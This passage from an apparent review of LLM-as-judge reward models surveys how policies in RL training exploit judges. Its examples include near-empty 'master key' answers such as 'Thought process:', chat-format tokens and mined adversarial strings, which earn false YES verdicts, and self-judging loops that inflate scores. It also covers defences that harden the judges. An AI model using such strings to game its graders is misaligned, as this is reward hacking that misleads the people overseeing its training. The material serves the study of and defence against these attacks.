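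Judges that compared two texts were much harder to fool. When FlanT5-xl chose the better of two summaries, adding a four-word phrase to one raised its average chance of winning from 50% to only 51.3%. The largest rise in any pairwise test was to 57.1%. A likely reason is that a text with the phrase has to beat whatever text it is up against, whereas a judge that scores one text at a time has nothing to compare it with. The team also showed the judge each pair in both orders, so a phrase had to favour the first text in one order and the second in the other. This seems to explain little of the robustness, because the judge was nearly as robust when the team fixed the position of the text with the phrase.

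### A policy that stopped answering

Raina and colleagues had to search for their phrases, but Zhao and colleagues came across a similar weakness while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judging each answer against a reference. The smaller model learned to exploit the weakness, and its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When they tested the trained model on 5,000 other questions, it answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and nearly all the rest with openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct, even though its prompt included the reference answer.

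To see how widespread the problem was, the team compiled ten near-empty answers, which they call *master keys*. Four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three are the English openers "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution", and three are the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The team submitted each key as the complete answer to every question in five benchmarks. Two of these, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, cover general knowledge and reasoning. The other three cover mathematics at grade-school (GSM8K), high-school (MATH) and olympiad (AIME) level. None of the keys answers any question, so every YES from a judge is a false positive.

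The test covered twelve judges. Seven were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, GPT-o1, Claude-4 Sonnet, and two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. The other five were *verifiers*, judges fine-tuned to compare answers with references. Three of these already existed, and Zhao and colleagues trained the other two to resist master keys.

### The results by lineage

Zhao and colleagues group their judges into general-purpose models and verifiers. The table below groups them by lineage instead, so that readers can see whether related judges have similar weaknesses. It gives false-positive rates in per cent, averaged over the ten keys.

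| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 |
| Multi-sub RM (fine-tuned from the 7B model) | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
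| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 |

Among the Qwen models, belonging to the same family predicts little about how often a judge accepts these answers. Averaged over the benchmarks, the two sizes differ by 54 percentage points, while the larger one differs from Llama-3-70B by only 14. Qwen's rates also don't rise steadily with size. Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes and found the lowest rate at 0.5 billion parameters, a sharp rise at 1.5 and 3 billion, a fall at 7 and 14 billion, and another rise at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model's verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with GPT-4o's little more than chance would predict, so its low rate doesn't show that it judges well. Both Llama models have high rates, which could reflect something common to that family, but two sizes are too few to tell. These comparisons test only the effect of a shared family, not of a shared checkpoint.

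The policy and its judge came from the same family, but that probably doesn't explain why the training run collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was made from the same 7B checkpoint as the policy, so it is a closer relative than the 72B judge, yet it accepted "Thought process:" on only 4% to 24% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The 72B model accepted it on 67% to 91%. If the 7B model had been the judge, a policy that could solve more than a quarter of its questions would have earned more reward by trying to answer them.

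Multi-sub RM can be compared with the base model whose weights it started from, and with its teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which labelled the 160,000 answers in its training data as right or wrong. On the Multi-subject questions, the teacher accepts 51.4% of master keys and the base accepts 9.0%, but Multi-sub RM accepts only 0.1%. Distillation passed on a judge's favouritism in the experiments by Li and colleagues, but here it did not pass on the teacher's tendency to accept master keys. This is probably because the labelled answers were attempts to solve the questions. The student could have learned the teacher's mistake about "Solution" only if it had seen similar answers labelled as correct.

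The improvement over the base may come partly from the prompt. Zhao and colleagues gave all the general-purpose models the same prompt and each verifier its own. The shared prompt and Multi-sub RM's prompt both told the judge to reject unclear or incomplete solutions, but Multi-sub RM's also described the answer as the final step of an incomplete solution, which could affect how a judge treats a lone colon.

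The errors that remain in Multi-sub RM might still resemble those of its base. They are most common on NaturalReasoning, where the ten keys can be ranked by how often each judge accepts them. Multi-sub RM's ranking has a correlation of 0.84 with its base's, 0.83 with that of Llama-3-8B, which comes from another developer, and only 0.12 with its teacher's. Some keys are more effective than others across many judges, so a similar ranking is poor evidence that Multi-sub RM inherited its errors from its base.

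### Solving the question instead of reading the answer

Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that the largest Qwen models do so badly because they solve the question themselves and compare their own answer, rather than the policy's, with the reference. They noticed that Claude-4 sometimes did this, despite being instructed to compare the policy's answer with the reference. If the question is 7 × 8, the reference is 56 and the policy's answer is a colon, such a judge works out 56, sees that it matches the reference and replies YES. Larger models solve more questions, so this mistake would affect them more.

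The main evidence comes from removing the question, which leaves the judge only the policy's answer and the reference. The 72B model's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 51.4% to 4.9% on the Multi-subject questions. Removing the question is therefore an easy defence for mathematics. On NaturalReasoning, however, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The judge had no question to solve there and still accepted half the near-empty answers, so something else must have caused those errors. Zhao and colleagues also warn that in general reasoning a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

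A second experiment supports the hypothesis more than they claim. They asked four judges to reason in writing before giving a verdict, and took the majority of five verdicts. They concluded that the effect depends on the model and the subject. But on the mathematical benchmarks the rates, again in per cent, follow a clear pattern:

| Judge, with written reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
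| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.6 | 51.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.9 | 42.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 95.5 | 81.0 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 96.7 | 82.8 | 57.4 |

Every judge accepts keys most often on the easiest benchmark and least often on the hardest, and in both families the larger model accepts more than the smaller one on every benchmark. This pattern would be expected if a judge says YES whenever it solves the problem. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, written reasoning raised the acceptance rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%, perhaps because it let the model work out the answer. Llama-3-70B's 57.4% rate on olympiad problems seems higher than the share a model of its generation could solve unaided, but the reference answer was in the prompt and could have guided its working.

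The hypothesis fits the results less well when the judge writes no reasoning. Llama-3-8B accepted 79.1% of keys on GSM8K and 82.0% on AIME. If it accepted keys only when it had solved the problem, its rate should be much lower on AIME, so a general bias towards YES seems more likely. Claude-4, the model in which the team observed the behaviour, accepted 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME, the reverse of the expected pattern. General-Verifier, one of the existing verifiers, had a prompt that told it not to solve the question, yet it accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems and "Solution" on 0.1%. Solving the question can't explain that difference, because the questions and references were the same for both keys.

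Self-solving is therefore probably one of several causes. To the extent that it matters, a base contributes to the weakness partly through its mathematical ability, which unrelated bases may also have.

### Training on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues then tried to remove the weakness by training. They drew 20,000 questions from Multi-sub RM's training data, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. A typical fragment is just a statement that the mode, median and average must be found. They labelled these fragments NO, added them to the original 160,000 examples and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set. None of the ten master keys was in the added data.

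Master-RM-7B, the smaller of the new verifiers, has the same base and prompt as Multi-sub RM, and the same training data plus the added examples. Any difference between the two therefore comes from those examples or from randomness in training. The table compares both with their base on the master keys and on VerifyBench, a public test of judges that have reference answers. All figures are percentages.

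| Judge | Mean FPR on master keys | Accuracy, VerifyBench | Accuracy, VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 89.05 | 80.20 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 95.00 | 82.50 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 94.45 | 84.40 |

The repaired judge is about half a point less accurate on the standard test and nearly two points more accurate on the harder one. Agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, was 0.91 for Multi-sub RM and 0.90 for Master-RM-7B. These differences are small, so the repair seems to do almost no harm to the judge's performance.

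The extra examples account for only a small part of the improvement, though. Most of the fall in false positives, from 12.6% to 1.1%, had already occurred in Multi-sub RM, through either ordinary verifier training or its different prompt. They helped mainly on NaturalReasoning, where adding them reduced the rate from 5.2% to 0.7%.

The larger verifier, Master-RM-32B, accepts 0.8% of keys on average. Its base, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is in the size range where Qwen's rates are high, so developers can make a robust judge from a vulnerable base. But the test covers only answers that resemble the opening of a solution or contain almost nothing. The keys are also easy to vary. Zhao and colleagues collected sentences close in meaning to known keys, and one of them, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half the GSM8K problems. They did not report how the repaired verifiers handled these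 variants, and they left closing phrases, such as announcements of a final check, to future work.

### A wider audit

An answer without content can also make a claim, for example that it is correct or that the grader has already approved it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) collected 13 classes of such patterns to test mathematical judges, from lone symbols and random characters to text that poses as an instruction. As with Zhao and colleagues, the problem first appeared in training, where the policy began producing empty symbols and gibberish on its own. The researchers then added the other patterns to broaden the test.

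Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, added the reasoning openers to these 13 classes as a 14th and audited a newer set of judges, then trained policies against most of those judges. For the audit, they submitted one fixed string from each class as the answer to 471 mathematical problems, except for gibberish, which they generated anew for each problem. Most judges used one of two prompts from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, and the rest used their developers' prompts.

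The newest models can have very specific weaknesses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of problems and a false system notice on 0.6%, but it accepted a lone "{" on 84.7%. With the same prompt and settings, Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, never accepted the bracket. It accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4% and none of the other strings. Both models are far more robust overall than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems and "{" on 69%, but an audit that omitted the bracket would have passed Qwen3.6 as safe. Acceptance rates can also vary widely within one class of strings, and a judge's rate for the chosen string was up to 67 points away from its average for the class.

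Even a small, older judge can resist these strings. xVerify-0.5B-I, a half-billion-parameter verifier, accepted each of the 14 on at most 0.4% of problems. Unlike the smallest Qwen2.5 model, it was also good at ordinary grading. It correctly graded 98.5% of a balanced set of right and wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

### Base, fine-tuning and prompt

The audit includes one verifier together with its base, and the verifier was fooled more often. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a fine-tune of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for its base. For "Thought process:" the rates were 61% and 37%. But the verifier was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%. If these figures are taken at face value, fine-tuning improved the judge's grading of real attempts but made it almost five times as likely to accept "{".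 That is possible, because training on real attempts gives a judge no direct practice with empty ones.

But the two models again had different prompts. The verifier's prompt included the question and asked for a step-by-step explanation, while the base's prompt omitted the question and told the model to reject nonsensical answers. Both differences could favour the base, so the 50-point gap does not measure the effect of fine-tuning.

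The same model, with identical weights, can accept a near-empty answer at very different rates depending on how it is tested. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" on 12% of MATH problems. Lyu and colleagues also left out the question, and the model accepted the same string on 86% of their problems. The two studies used different problems, and Lyu and colleagues let the judge write up to 1,024 tokens, whereas Zhao and colleagues asked for a single word. Either difference could explain the gap. The 86% also suggests that judges don't accept such answers only because they try to solve the problem themselves, since this judge had no question to solve.

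Neither study compares a verifier with its base under the same prompt, so we don't know how much of a base's weakness survives fine-tuning. Finding out would require running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Multi-sub RM under both of their prompts, and doing the same for the DeepSeek pair. The existing results do show that a base's false-positive rate can't be relied on to predict the rates of judges fine-tuned from it. With the prompts the two teams used, Multi-sub RM was much more robust than its base, while R1-Distill-Verifier was much less robust than its own. The cleanest comparison, between Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B, shows that a modest amount of training data can make two judges with the same base differ.

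For developers, this means testing the finished judge with its actual prompt and a varied set of empty answers. Switching to a judge from another family doesn't replace that test. If Zhao and colleagues had switched from Qwen2.5-72B to Llama-3-70B after their run collapsed, the new judge would have accepted "Thought process:" more often on four of the five benchmarks.

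## Judge-fooling strings tried within and across model families

A fixed list of near-empty answers, such as the ten master keys, can expose only the weaknesses its compilers thought of. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) had language models propose the strings. They collected short continuations that a model was likely to write where an answer belongs, and kept those that changed the model's verdict on a wrong answer from NO to YES. The strings came from six general-purpose models (three Qwen, two Llama and one Gemma). Knowing each string's source family let the team compare how a judge handles strings from its own family and from others.

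Likely continuations matter because reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy writes. A string's *perplexity* measures how improbable it is under a given model. At a perplexity of 10, each token has an average probability of about one in ten, so a three-token string turns up roughly once in 1,000 answers. At a perplexity of one million, it would turn up once in 10¹⁸ answers. The most natural string for each question in this collection had a perplexity between 1 and 100, compared with 10⁶ to 10⁸ for strings from a gradient-based search. Choosing the most natural string favours larger collections, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of at least four orders of magnitude.

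A policy from the same family as the source model probably gives these strings similar probabilities, so it could write them without an attacker. Model family may therefore affect what the policy writes as well as what the judge accepts.

### A verdict as a readout

These judges reply with a single word. Just before that word, the last layer of the network holds one activation vector $\mathbf{h}$, and the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The verdict depends on the gap between two of those scores:

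$$F = z_{\text{no}} - z_{\text{yes}} \approx (\mathbf{w}_{\text{no}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{yes}}) \cdot \mathbf{h} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_{\text{no}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{yes}}$ are the weight vectors for the two words and $b$ is a constant. The judge outputs NO when $F$ is positive and YES when it is negative. As in the invented example with Judges A and B, the judge's readout is the difference $\mathbf{w}_{\text{no}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{yes}}$. A string turns a NO into a YES when it moves $\mathbf{h}$ far enough in the opposite direction to make $F$ negative.

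Li, Wu and Liu checked that the first word carries the verdict. In 1,000 tests on five models, the first word was always YES or NO. In another 1,200 tests with adversarial strings, every YES within the first ten tokens came at the first position.

They then measured how the successful strings moved $\mathbf{h}$ in one model from each family. Between 40% and 60% of the variation in these shifts lay along a single direction, compared with less than 0.04% expected for random shifts. The average shift also pointed against the NO-minus-YES direction, which decides the verdict, with cosines of −0.175 for Qwen2.5-7B, −0.154 for Gemma-3-4B and −0.084 for Llama-3.2-3B. The sign of these cosines is weak evidence of a mechanism because, as the paper acknowledges, the analysis includes only successful strings. By the formula, a string can succeed only by pushing $\mathbf{h}$ against that direction. The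 small size of the cosines is more informative because squaring them shows that about 3% or less of the average shift's squared length lies along the NO-minus-YES direction.

Linear readouts can also show how fragile a verdict is. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict which verdicts on pairs of answers would change when the answers were swapped. On a benchmark not used for fitting, the probes ranked a verdict that changed above one that did not 69% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge.

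A judge fine-tuned from a base starts with the base's weight vectors for YES and NO, so it could inherit both the base's representations and the way the base turns them into an answer. *AdvJudge-Zero* doesn't compare these vectors between a base and its fine-tunes. Further training can also change which words express the verdict. Omni-Judge, a judge of mathematical answers built on Llama-3 8B, replies TRUE or FALSE, so its verdict depends on a different pair of weight vectors.

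### Replacing a wrong answer or following it

In the paper's main test, the string is the entire answer. The false-positive rate exceeded 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of six judges and four benchmarks (AIME, MATH, GSM8K and the Multi-subject questions). These rates are not comparable with the averages Zhao and colleagues reported for master keys, because here a problem counts as a false positive if *any* string in a large pool gets a YES.

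For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the top-ranked string worked on 32.7% of problems. The best ten together covered 61.5%, the best 70 covered 71.0%, and the whole pool of 936 covered 99.85%. If ten strings each worked on 32.7% of problems independently, they would cover about 98%, so the strongest strings must work on many of the same problems. Across all the combinations analysed this way, the median string had a false-positive rate of 30.3%, which is still high for a fragment with no answer in it.

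A policy in training usually writes something that looks like an attempt at the problem, so a second test put each string after a wrong answer. The wrong answer came from another problem and appeared in an ordinary concluding sentence. As before, the rates count a success if any string in the pool fools the judge.

| Judge | Family of base | FPR, string after a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | Llama | 58.1 |
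| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-RLVR | Qwen | 0.0 |
| Master-RM-7B | Qwen | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma | 8.0 |

Without a string, the judges accepted at most 2% of the wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, treats the 22-of-24 result as an upper bound and reports these lower figures alongside it. *AdvJudge-Zero* describes the same limitation.

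The paper presents the table as showing a difference between families, with Llama-based judges vulnerable and the others mostly robust. That conclusion depends heavily on Omni-Judge. The 95% confidence interval for Llama-3.2-3B runs from 21.8% to 34.1%, which includes the rate for Qwen3-30B, and the Qwen judge was tested on a larger pool of strings. Rates within Qwen also vary widely, from zero to 23%, and there are again only two Llama judges.

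### Own-family and other-family strings

The most direct test of lineage is to group the strings by the model family on which the search found them. The table gives false-positive rates for three judges before any defensive training. As before, the string is the whole answer, and any string in the pool can succeed.

| Judge | Own-family pool | FPR (%) | Other-family pool | FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
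| Omni-Judge (Llama) | 265 strings | 99.1 | 572 strings | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 416 strings | 99.4 | 421 strings | 98.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-RLVR | 416 strings | 4.8 | 421 strings | 1.5 |

Strings from Omni-Judge's own model family are much more effective at fooling it than strings from other families. The number of strings can't explain the gap, because the own-family pool was smaller. The gap is narrower on easier problems. Other-family strings worked on 2% of AIME problems and 62% of the easier GSM8K problems, while own-family strings worked on almost all problems in both.

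Family makes almost no difference for Qwen3-30B, even though its own-family pool had an unfair advantage because the search ran on Qwen3-30B, among other models. Strings from Llama and Gemma worked on 98.3% of problems. A developer who paired a Llama policy with this judge to avoid shared weaknesses would have gained very little against these strings.

The third judge, the verifier that Zhao and colleagues call Multi-sub RM, tests a closer relationship, because some of the Qwen strings were found on its own base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of those strings had changed at least one of the base's verdicts. Yet the whole Qwen pool got a false YES from the verifier on only 4.8% of problems. Own-family strings were about three times as effective as others, the same ratio as for Omni-Judge, but both rates were low. As with the master keys, the verifier has little of its base's weakness despite the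 shared checkpoint.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of model family, because the pools differ in content as well as size, and the Llama pool contains many more strings that imitate the chat format. A fair comparison would match the pools by type of string and by how well the strings fool their source models, then test both pools on judges from each family. Without that match, a high success rate on judges from the same family could mean that models in the same family share a weakness, or that the strings from that family happen to be stronger.

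The paper also tests transfer within Llama, from a 3-billion-parameter model to LMUnit-70B, a scorer built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. LMUnit gives scores from 1 to 5, so the paper counts a score of at least 4 for a rejected answer as a false positive. The reported false-positive rate rose from 37.7% without a string to 80.9% with one, and the average score rose from 2.68 to 4.16.

These numbers may be unreliable. The 80.9% averages the best result at each of six string lengths. The paper describes these results as shares of 100 answers, which would be whole percentages, but each one equals 20 divided by the number of strings tested at that length. At a length of two tokens, for example, the team tested 27 strings and reported 74.1%, which is 20/27. The baseline isn't a whole percentage either, and it fits 20/53. The test suggests that some strings transfer to a larger related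 model with a different kind of output, but it doesn't establish how often. It also can't show that being related helped, because it includes no large scorer from another family.

### Weaknesses in the chat format

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence, in which special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that model families use different tokens for this. If the answer being judged contains the markers of the judge's own family, the judge may treat what follows as a new turn rather than part of the answer. A judge from another family will usually process the same characters as ordinary text. A policy and a judge can share this weakness because they share a chat format and a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

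Models that share no weights can still share weaknesses if they use the same tokenizer. GPT-J 6B and Phi-2 come from different developers, but both use GPT-2's tokenizer. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found that both have many more under-trained tokens (vocabulary entries rarely seen in training) than GPT-2, probably because their training data differ more from the data used to build the tokenizer. Models with the same tokenizer don't have all the same faults, though. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 shared 65% of the tokens that made them misbehave, while the Llama 2 models shared 34%.

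In Omni-Judge's own-family pool, about 44% of the strings imitate the chat format by opening or closing a turn. To see how much depends on strings of this kind, Li, Wu and Liu removed every string that contained a special token, a role name, a verdict word or a heading from the grading prompt. They applied this filter to the other-family pools:

| Judge | FPR, full other-family pool (%) | FPR after filtering (%) |
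|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 30.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 98.3 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-RLVR | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Omni-Judge's false positives almost disappeared, while Qwen3-30B's hardly changed. A single everyday word of the kind that opens a chatbot's reply got a YES from Qwen3-30B on 50% to 87% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The team also tried cleaning the input as a deployed system might, by deleting special tokens and standardising spaces before passing the answer to the judge. Qwen3-30B's rate was 96% without cleaning and 97% with it. No cleaning program can remove ordinary words without damaging legitimate answers.

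The filtering result does not prove that cleaning would protect Omni-Judge. The filter was much stricter than a practical cleaner, since it also discarded strings with common words such as "answer", and it was tested only on other-family strings, whereas the 99.1% rate comes from the own-family pool. The most informative test would be to apply the filter to Omni-Judge's own-family pool, about half of which is short, ordinary fragments. If those fragments alone produced a high rate, the inherited weakness would go beyond the chat format.

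Some confusion about who is speaking may also remain after the markers are removed. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that models infer a text's role largely from its style. When assistant-style text appeared inside tool-output tags, the models' internal role measure still identified 85% to 98% of it as assistant text. An answer written like a judge's reply could cause similar confusion without any special tokens.

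### Strings from the judge itself

A search of Omni-Judge's own likely continuations found no string that fooled it widely. The search produced 526 strings that got a TRUE verdict, but a filter removed 491 of them because they contained the reference answer to at least one of the 50 search problems, so many of the TRUE verdicts were correct. Each of the remaining 35 strings worked on just one problem. The filter may have discarded a few real errors, since it removed a string if any reference answer appeared in it.

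Training Omni-Judge as a judge seems to have changed what it writes more than what it accepts. When prompted for an answer, it now writes plausible ones, while the general-purpose Llama models still write the format fragments that fool Omni-Judge. Li, Wu and Liu conclude that the danger comes from what policies naturally write. A developer who samples strings only from the finished judge could therefore miss weaknesses that a policy from the same family would find.

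Strings that work on many problems matter more in training than strings that work on one. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) showed this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a small transformer that learned 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted one wrong answer per problem, which kept its false-positive rate fixed, while the team varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. At the start, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. After training, the share averaged 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all 64 had the same one. With the same wrong answer for all 64, the share ranged from 2% to 56% over ten runs, and the median run ended below its starting point. At three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average.

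This is because every problem trains the same weights. A string gains probability from problems where the checker accepts it and loses probability from problems where the checker rejects it. In a simplified version of the theory, the string gains probability overall when the share of problems that accept it exceeds the policy's average reward. A string that works on a third of problems would then gain probability if the average reward were 0.15, but not if it were 0.6. Li, Pandey and Chen caution that this rule covers only one part of the change and does not predict where training ends. It is still a reason to judge the risk to a training run by the rate for a single string rather than the rate for a pool of 936.

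### Hardening within and across families

Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned each of the three judges on 10,000 examples to repair it. Half the examples were correct answers. The other half were wrong answers and strings from the judge's own family, with each string either alone or inside a plausible sentence. The team drew the strings at random in the first version, and sampled equally from nine types of string in the second. False-positive rates are again in per cent, and the string is the whole answer.

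| Judge and strings | No defence | Random sampling | Equal sampling by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, own family | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Omni-Judge, other families | 30.4 | 32.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, own family | 99.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, other families | 98.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 verifier, own family | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 verifier, other families | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The own-family rows test the judges on the strings they were trained on, paired with different problems, so they don't show how the judges handle new strings from their own family. The other-family rows are a better test of whether the repair generalises, and for Qwen3-30B it clearly does. Training it to reject Qwen strings almost eliminated its false positives on Llama and Gemma strings, as expected if ordinary text from any family triggers the same weakness.

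Random sampling gave Omni-Judge no protection against strings found on other model families. On the Multi-subject questions, 99% of the remaining errors came from strings that imitate the reference-answer heading in the grading prompt. The search had found these strings on Qwen models, and the Llama pool lacked them. Sampling equally from each type of string reduced the average error rate to 10%, perhaps because it gave rare types more weight.

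Training on more strings can make a judge easier to fool with strings from other model families. With ten training strings spread across the types, the rate at which other-family strings fooled Omni-Judge fell to 4.0%. With 50, most of the added strings belonged to two types, and the rate rose to 99.9%, far above that of the undefended judge, although Omni-Judge still rejected nearly all strings from its own family. The team trained only one judge at each setting, so chance may have contributed. The Qwen2.5 verifier's rate stayed at or below 1% at every setting.

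A new search produced 3,954 strings that the first had missed, about 93% of them from Llama-3.2-3B and the rest from Qwen2.5-7B. Omni-Judge accepted at least one of them on 12.3% of problems after equal sampling and 31.0% after random sampling. The randomly trained Qwen3-30B and Qwen2.5 verifier did so on 10.3% and 8.8% of problems, far above their other-family rates in the table. The much larger pool of strings may explain this, since it gives a judge more chances to fail on each problem.

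### What a policy found in training

The final check was to train a policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with GRPO against the Qwen3-30B judge, before and after the judge was hardened by random sampling. Each run produced 8,000 answers to MATH problems. Five of ten runs against the original judge collected at least 200 false positives, which the paper counts as a collapse, and none of the ten against the hardened judge did. The average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. On GSM8K, three of ten runs collapsed before hardening and none after.

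Hardening worked, although the policy had mostly found a different weakness from the one the string pools targeted. Across both benchmarks, 88% of the original judge's 13,190 false positives were empty answers, and around 2% were outputs that resembled chat formatting or a standard assistant instruction. The hardened judge accepted only 74 empty answers, down from 11,594, so training on the strings also repaired the weakness that the policy had found.

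The policy and judge were Qwen models from different generations. The experiment tested no policy from another family against this judge, so it provides little evidence about whether their relationship made collapse more likely. Qwen2.5-7B, a stronger Qwen policy, exploited the same judge less, with 96, 164 and 191 false positives in three runs. That fits the simplified rule above, since a policy that solves more problems gains less from a string that only sometimes works.

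The same small Qwen policy also trained against Omni-Judge, but it never produced the chat-format strings that fool that judge. Even the undefended run did not collapse. Lyu and colleagues define *exposure* as how often a policy produces a pattern, multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Omni-Judge's weakness was severe, but this policy's exposure to it was close to zero. They skipped training against one judge because they expected fewer than 0.17 rewarded cases per step. A Llama policy might write Llama's markers more often, so sharing a family with the judge could add a risk that the judge's error rate does not measure. *AdvJudge-Zero* reports no such run.

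A low acceptance rate for strings found on other models did not guarantee safe training either. General-Verifier accepted such strings on fewer than 4% of problems, yet all five runs that used it as the reward collapsed. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and when a policy's solution broke off without an answer, it sometimes supplied one in that reasoning and then approved the solution.

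## One model as both policy and judge

In the experiments described so far, the policy and its judge came from the same model family at most, and even then they usually differed in size or generation. The two are most closely related when one model does both jobs, so if shared weights make a judge easier to fool, the effect should be largest in that case.

In an early experiment of this kind, which involved no training, Pan, He and colleagues (2024, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. In each round, one copy of the model scored the essay against a rubric and wrote comments, and another rewrote the essay in response. The judge's scores climbed well above those of human graders, whose ratings fell in the last round. When GPT-4 filled both roles, its scores were also inflated, but the human ratings rose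 in the later rounds.

Identical weights alone did not inflate the judge's scores in Pan and colleagues' experiment, and the shared conversation seems to have been necessary. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which graded each essay without access to the earlier rounds, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between judge and humans also lost statistical significance when author and judge had different amounts of the history. Pan and colleagues suspected that author and judge relied on the same shortcuts because they were the same model, but they never paired an author with a judge from another model, so the experiment leaves open whether identical weights contributed at all.

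### Training on the model's own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own judgments. The model answered grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and scored its answers from 0 to 1 without a reference answer, accepting those that scored 0.5 or more. In each of two rounds, it wrote and scored four answers to each of 128 questions. Zhou trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two answers to one question and makes the preferred one more likely. Each pair contained an accepted answer, which was preferred, and a rejected one.

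A check compared the policy's final answers on 1,319 test problems with the known answers, which never appeared in a prompt and played no part in training. Over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. By the end, the judge accepted right answers only about 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

As a control, Zhou ran the same loop but chose the preferred answers by whether they were actually correct. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the inflation did not appear, so DPO itself was not responsible for it.

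The 20% accuracy is very low for this model and results from the experiment's design. Zhou switched off the model's reasoning mode and told it to return only a final answer and a short trace in a fixed format. When Qwen3-4B works through the same problems as a judge, it gets 93% right. With reasoning suppressed, about four in five of the policy's answers were wrong, which gave the judge many wrong answers to accept. The policy also had little chance of earning reward by improving, since even the control gained only three points. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a policy has little chance to improve and its judge is lenient, but not how often this happens to policies that reason normally.

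Other work shows that a model can learn from its own judgments. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, with a frozen copy of the model as the judge. When the judge's prompt was loosely worded, as in three of the four versions tested, the policy found wrong answers that the judge accepted. With the fourth, more explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20% over its starting point, much like a policy rewarded by a program that checked the arithmetic.

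The policy and judge were as closely related in this experiment as in Zhou's, but the judge's task was easier. The judge received only the text inside the answer tags, so an explanation could not affect its verdict. Checking a Countdown solution also takes only one line of arithmetic, while checking the answer to a word problem takes most of the work of solving it. Simonds and colleagues revised their prompt repeatedly to reduce false positives, so their success depended on finding a prompt that the policy did not exploit.

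### Whether other judges accept the same errors

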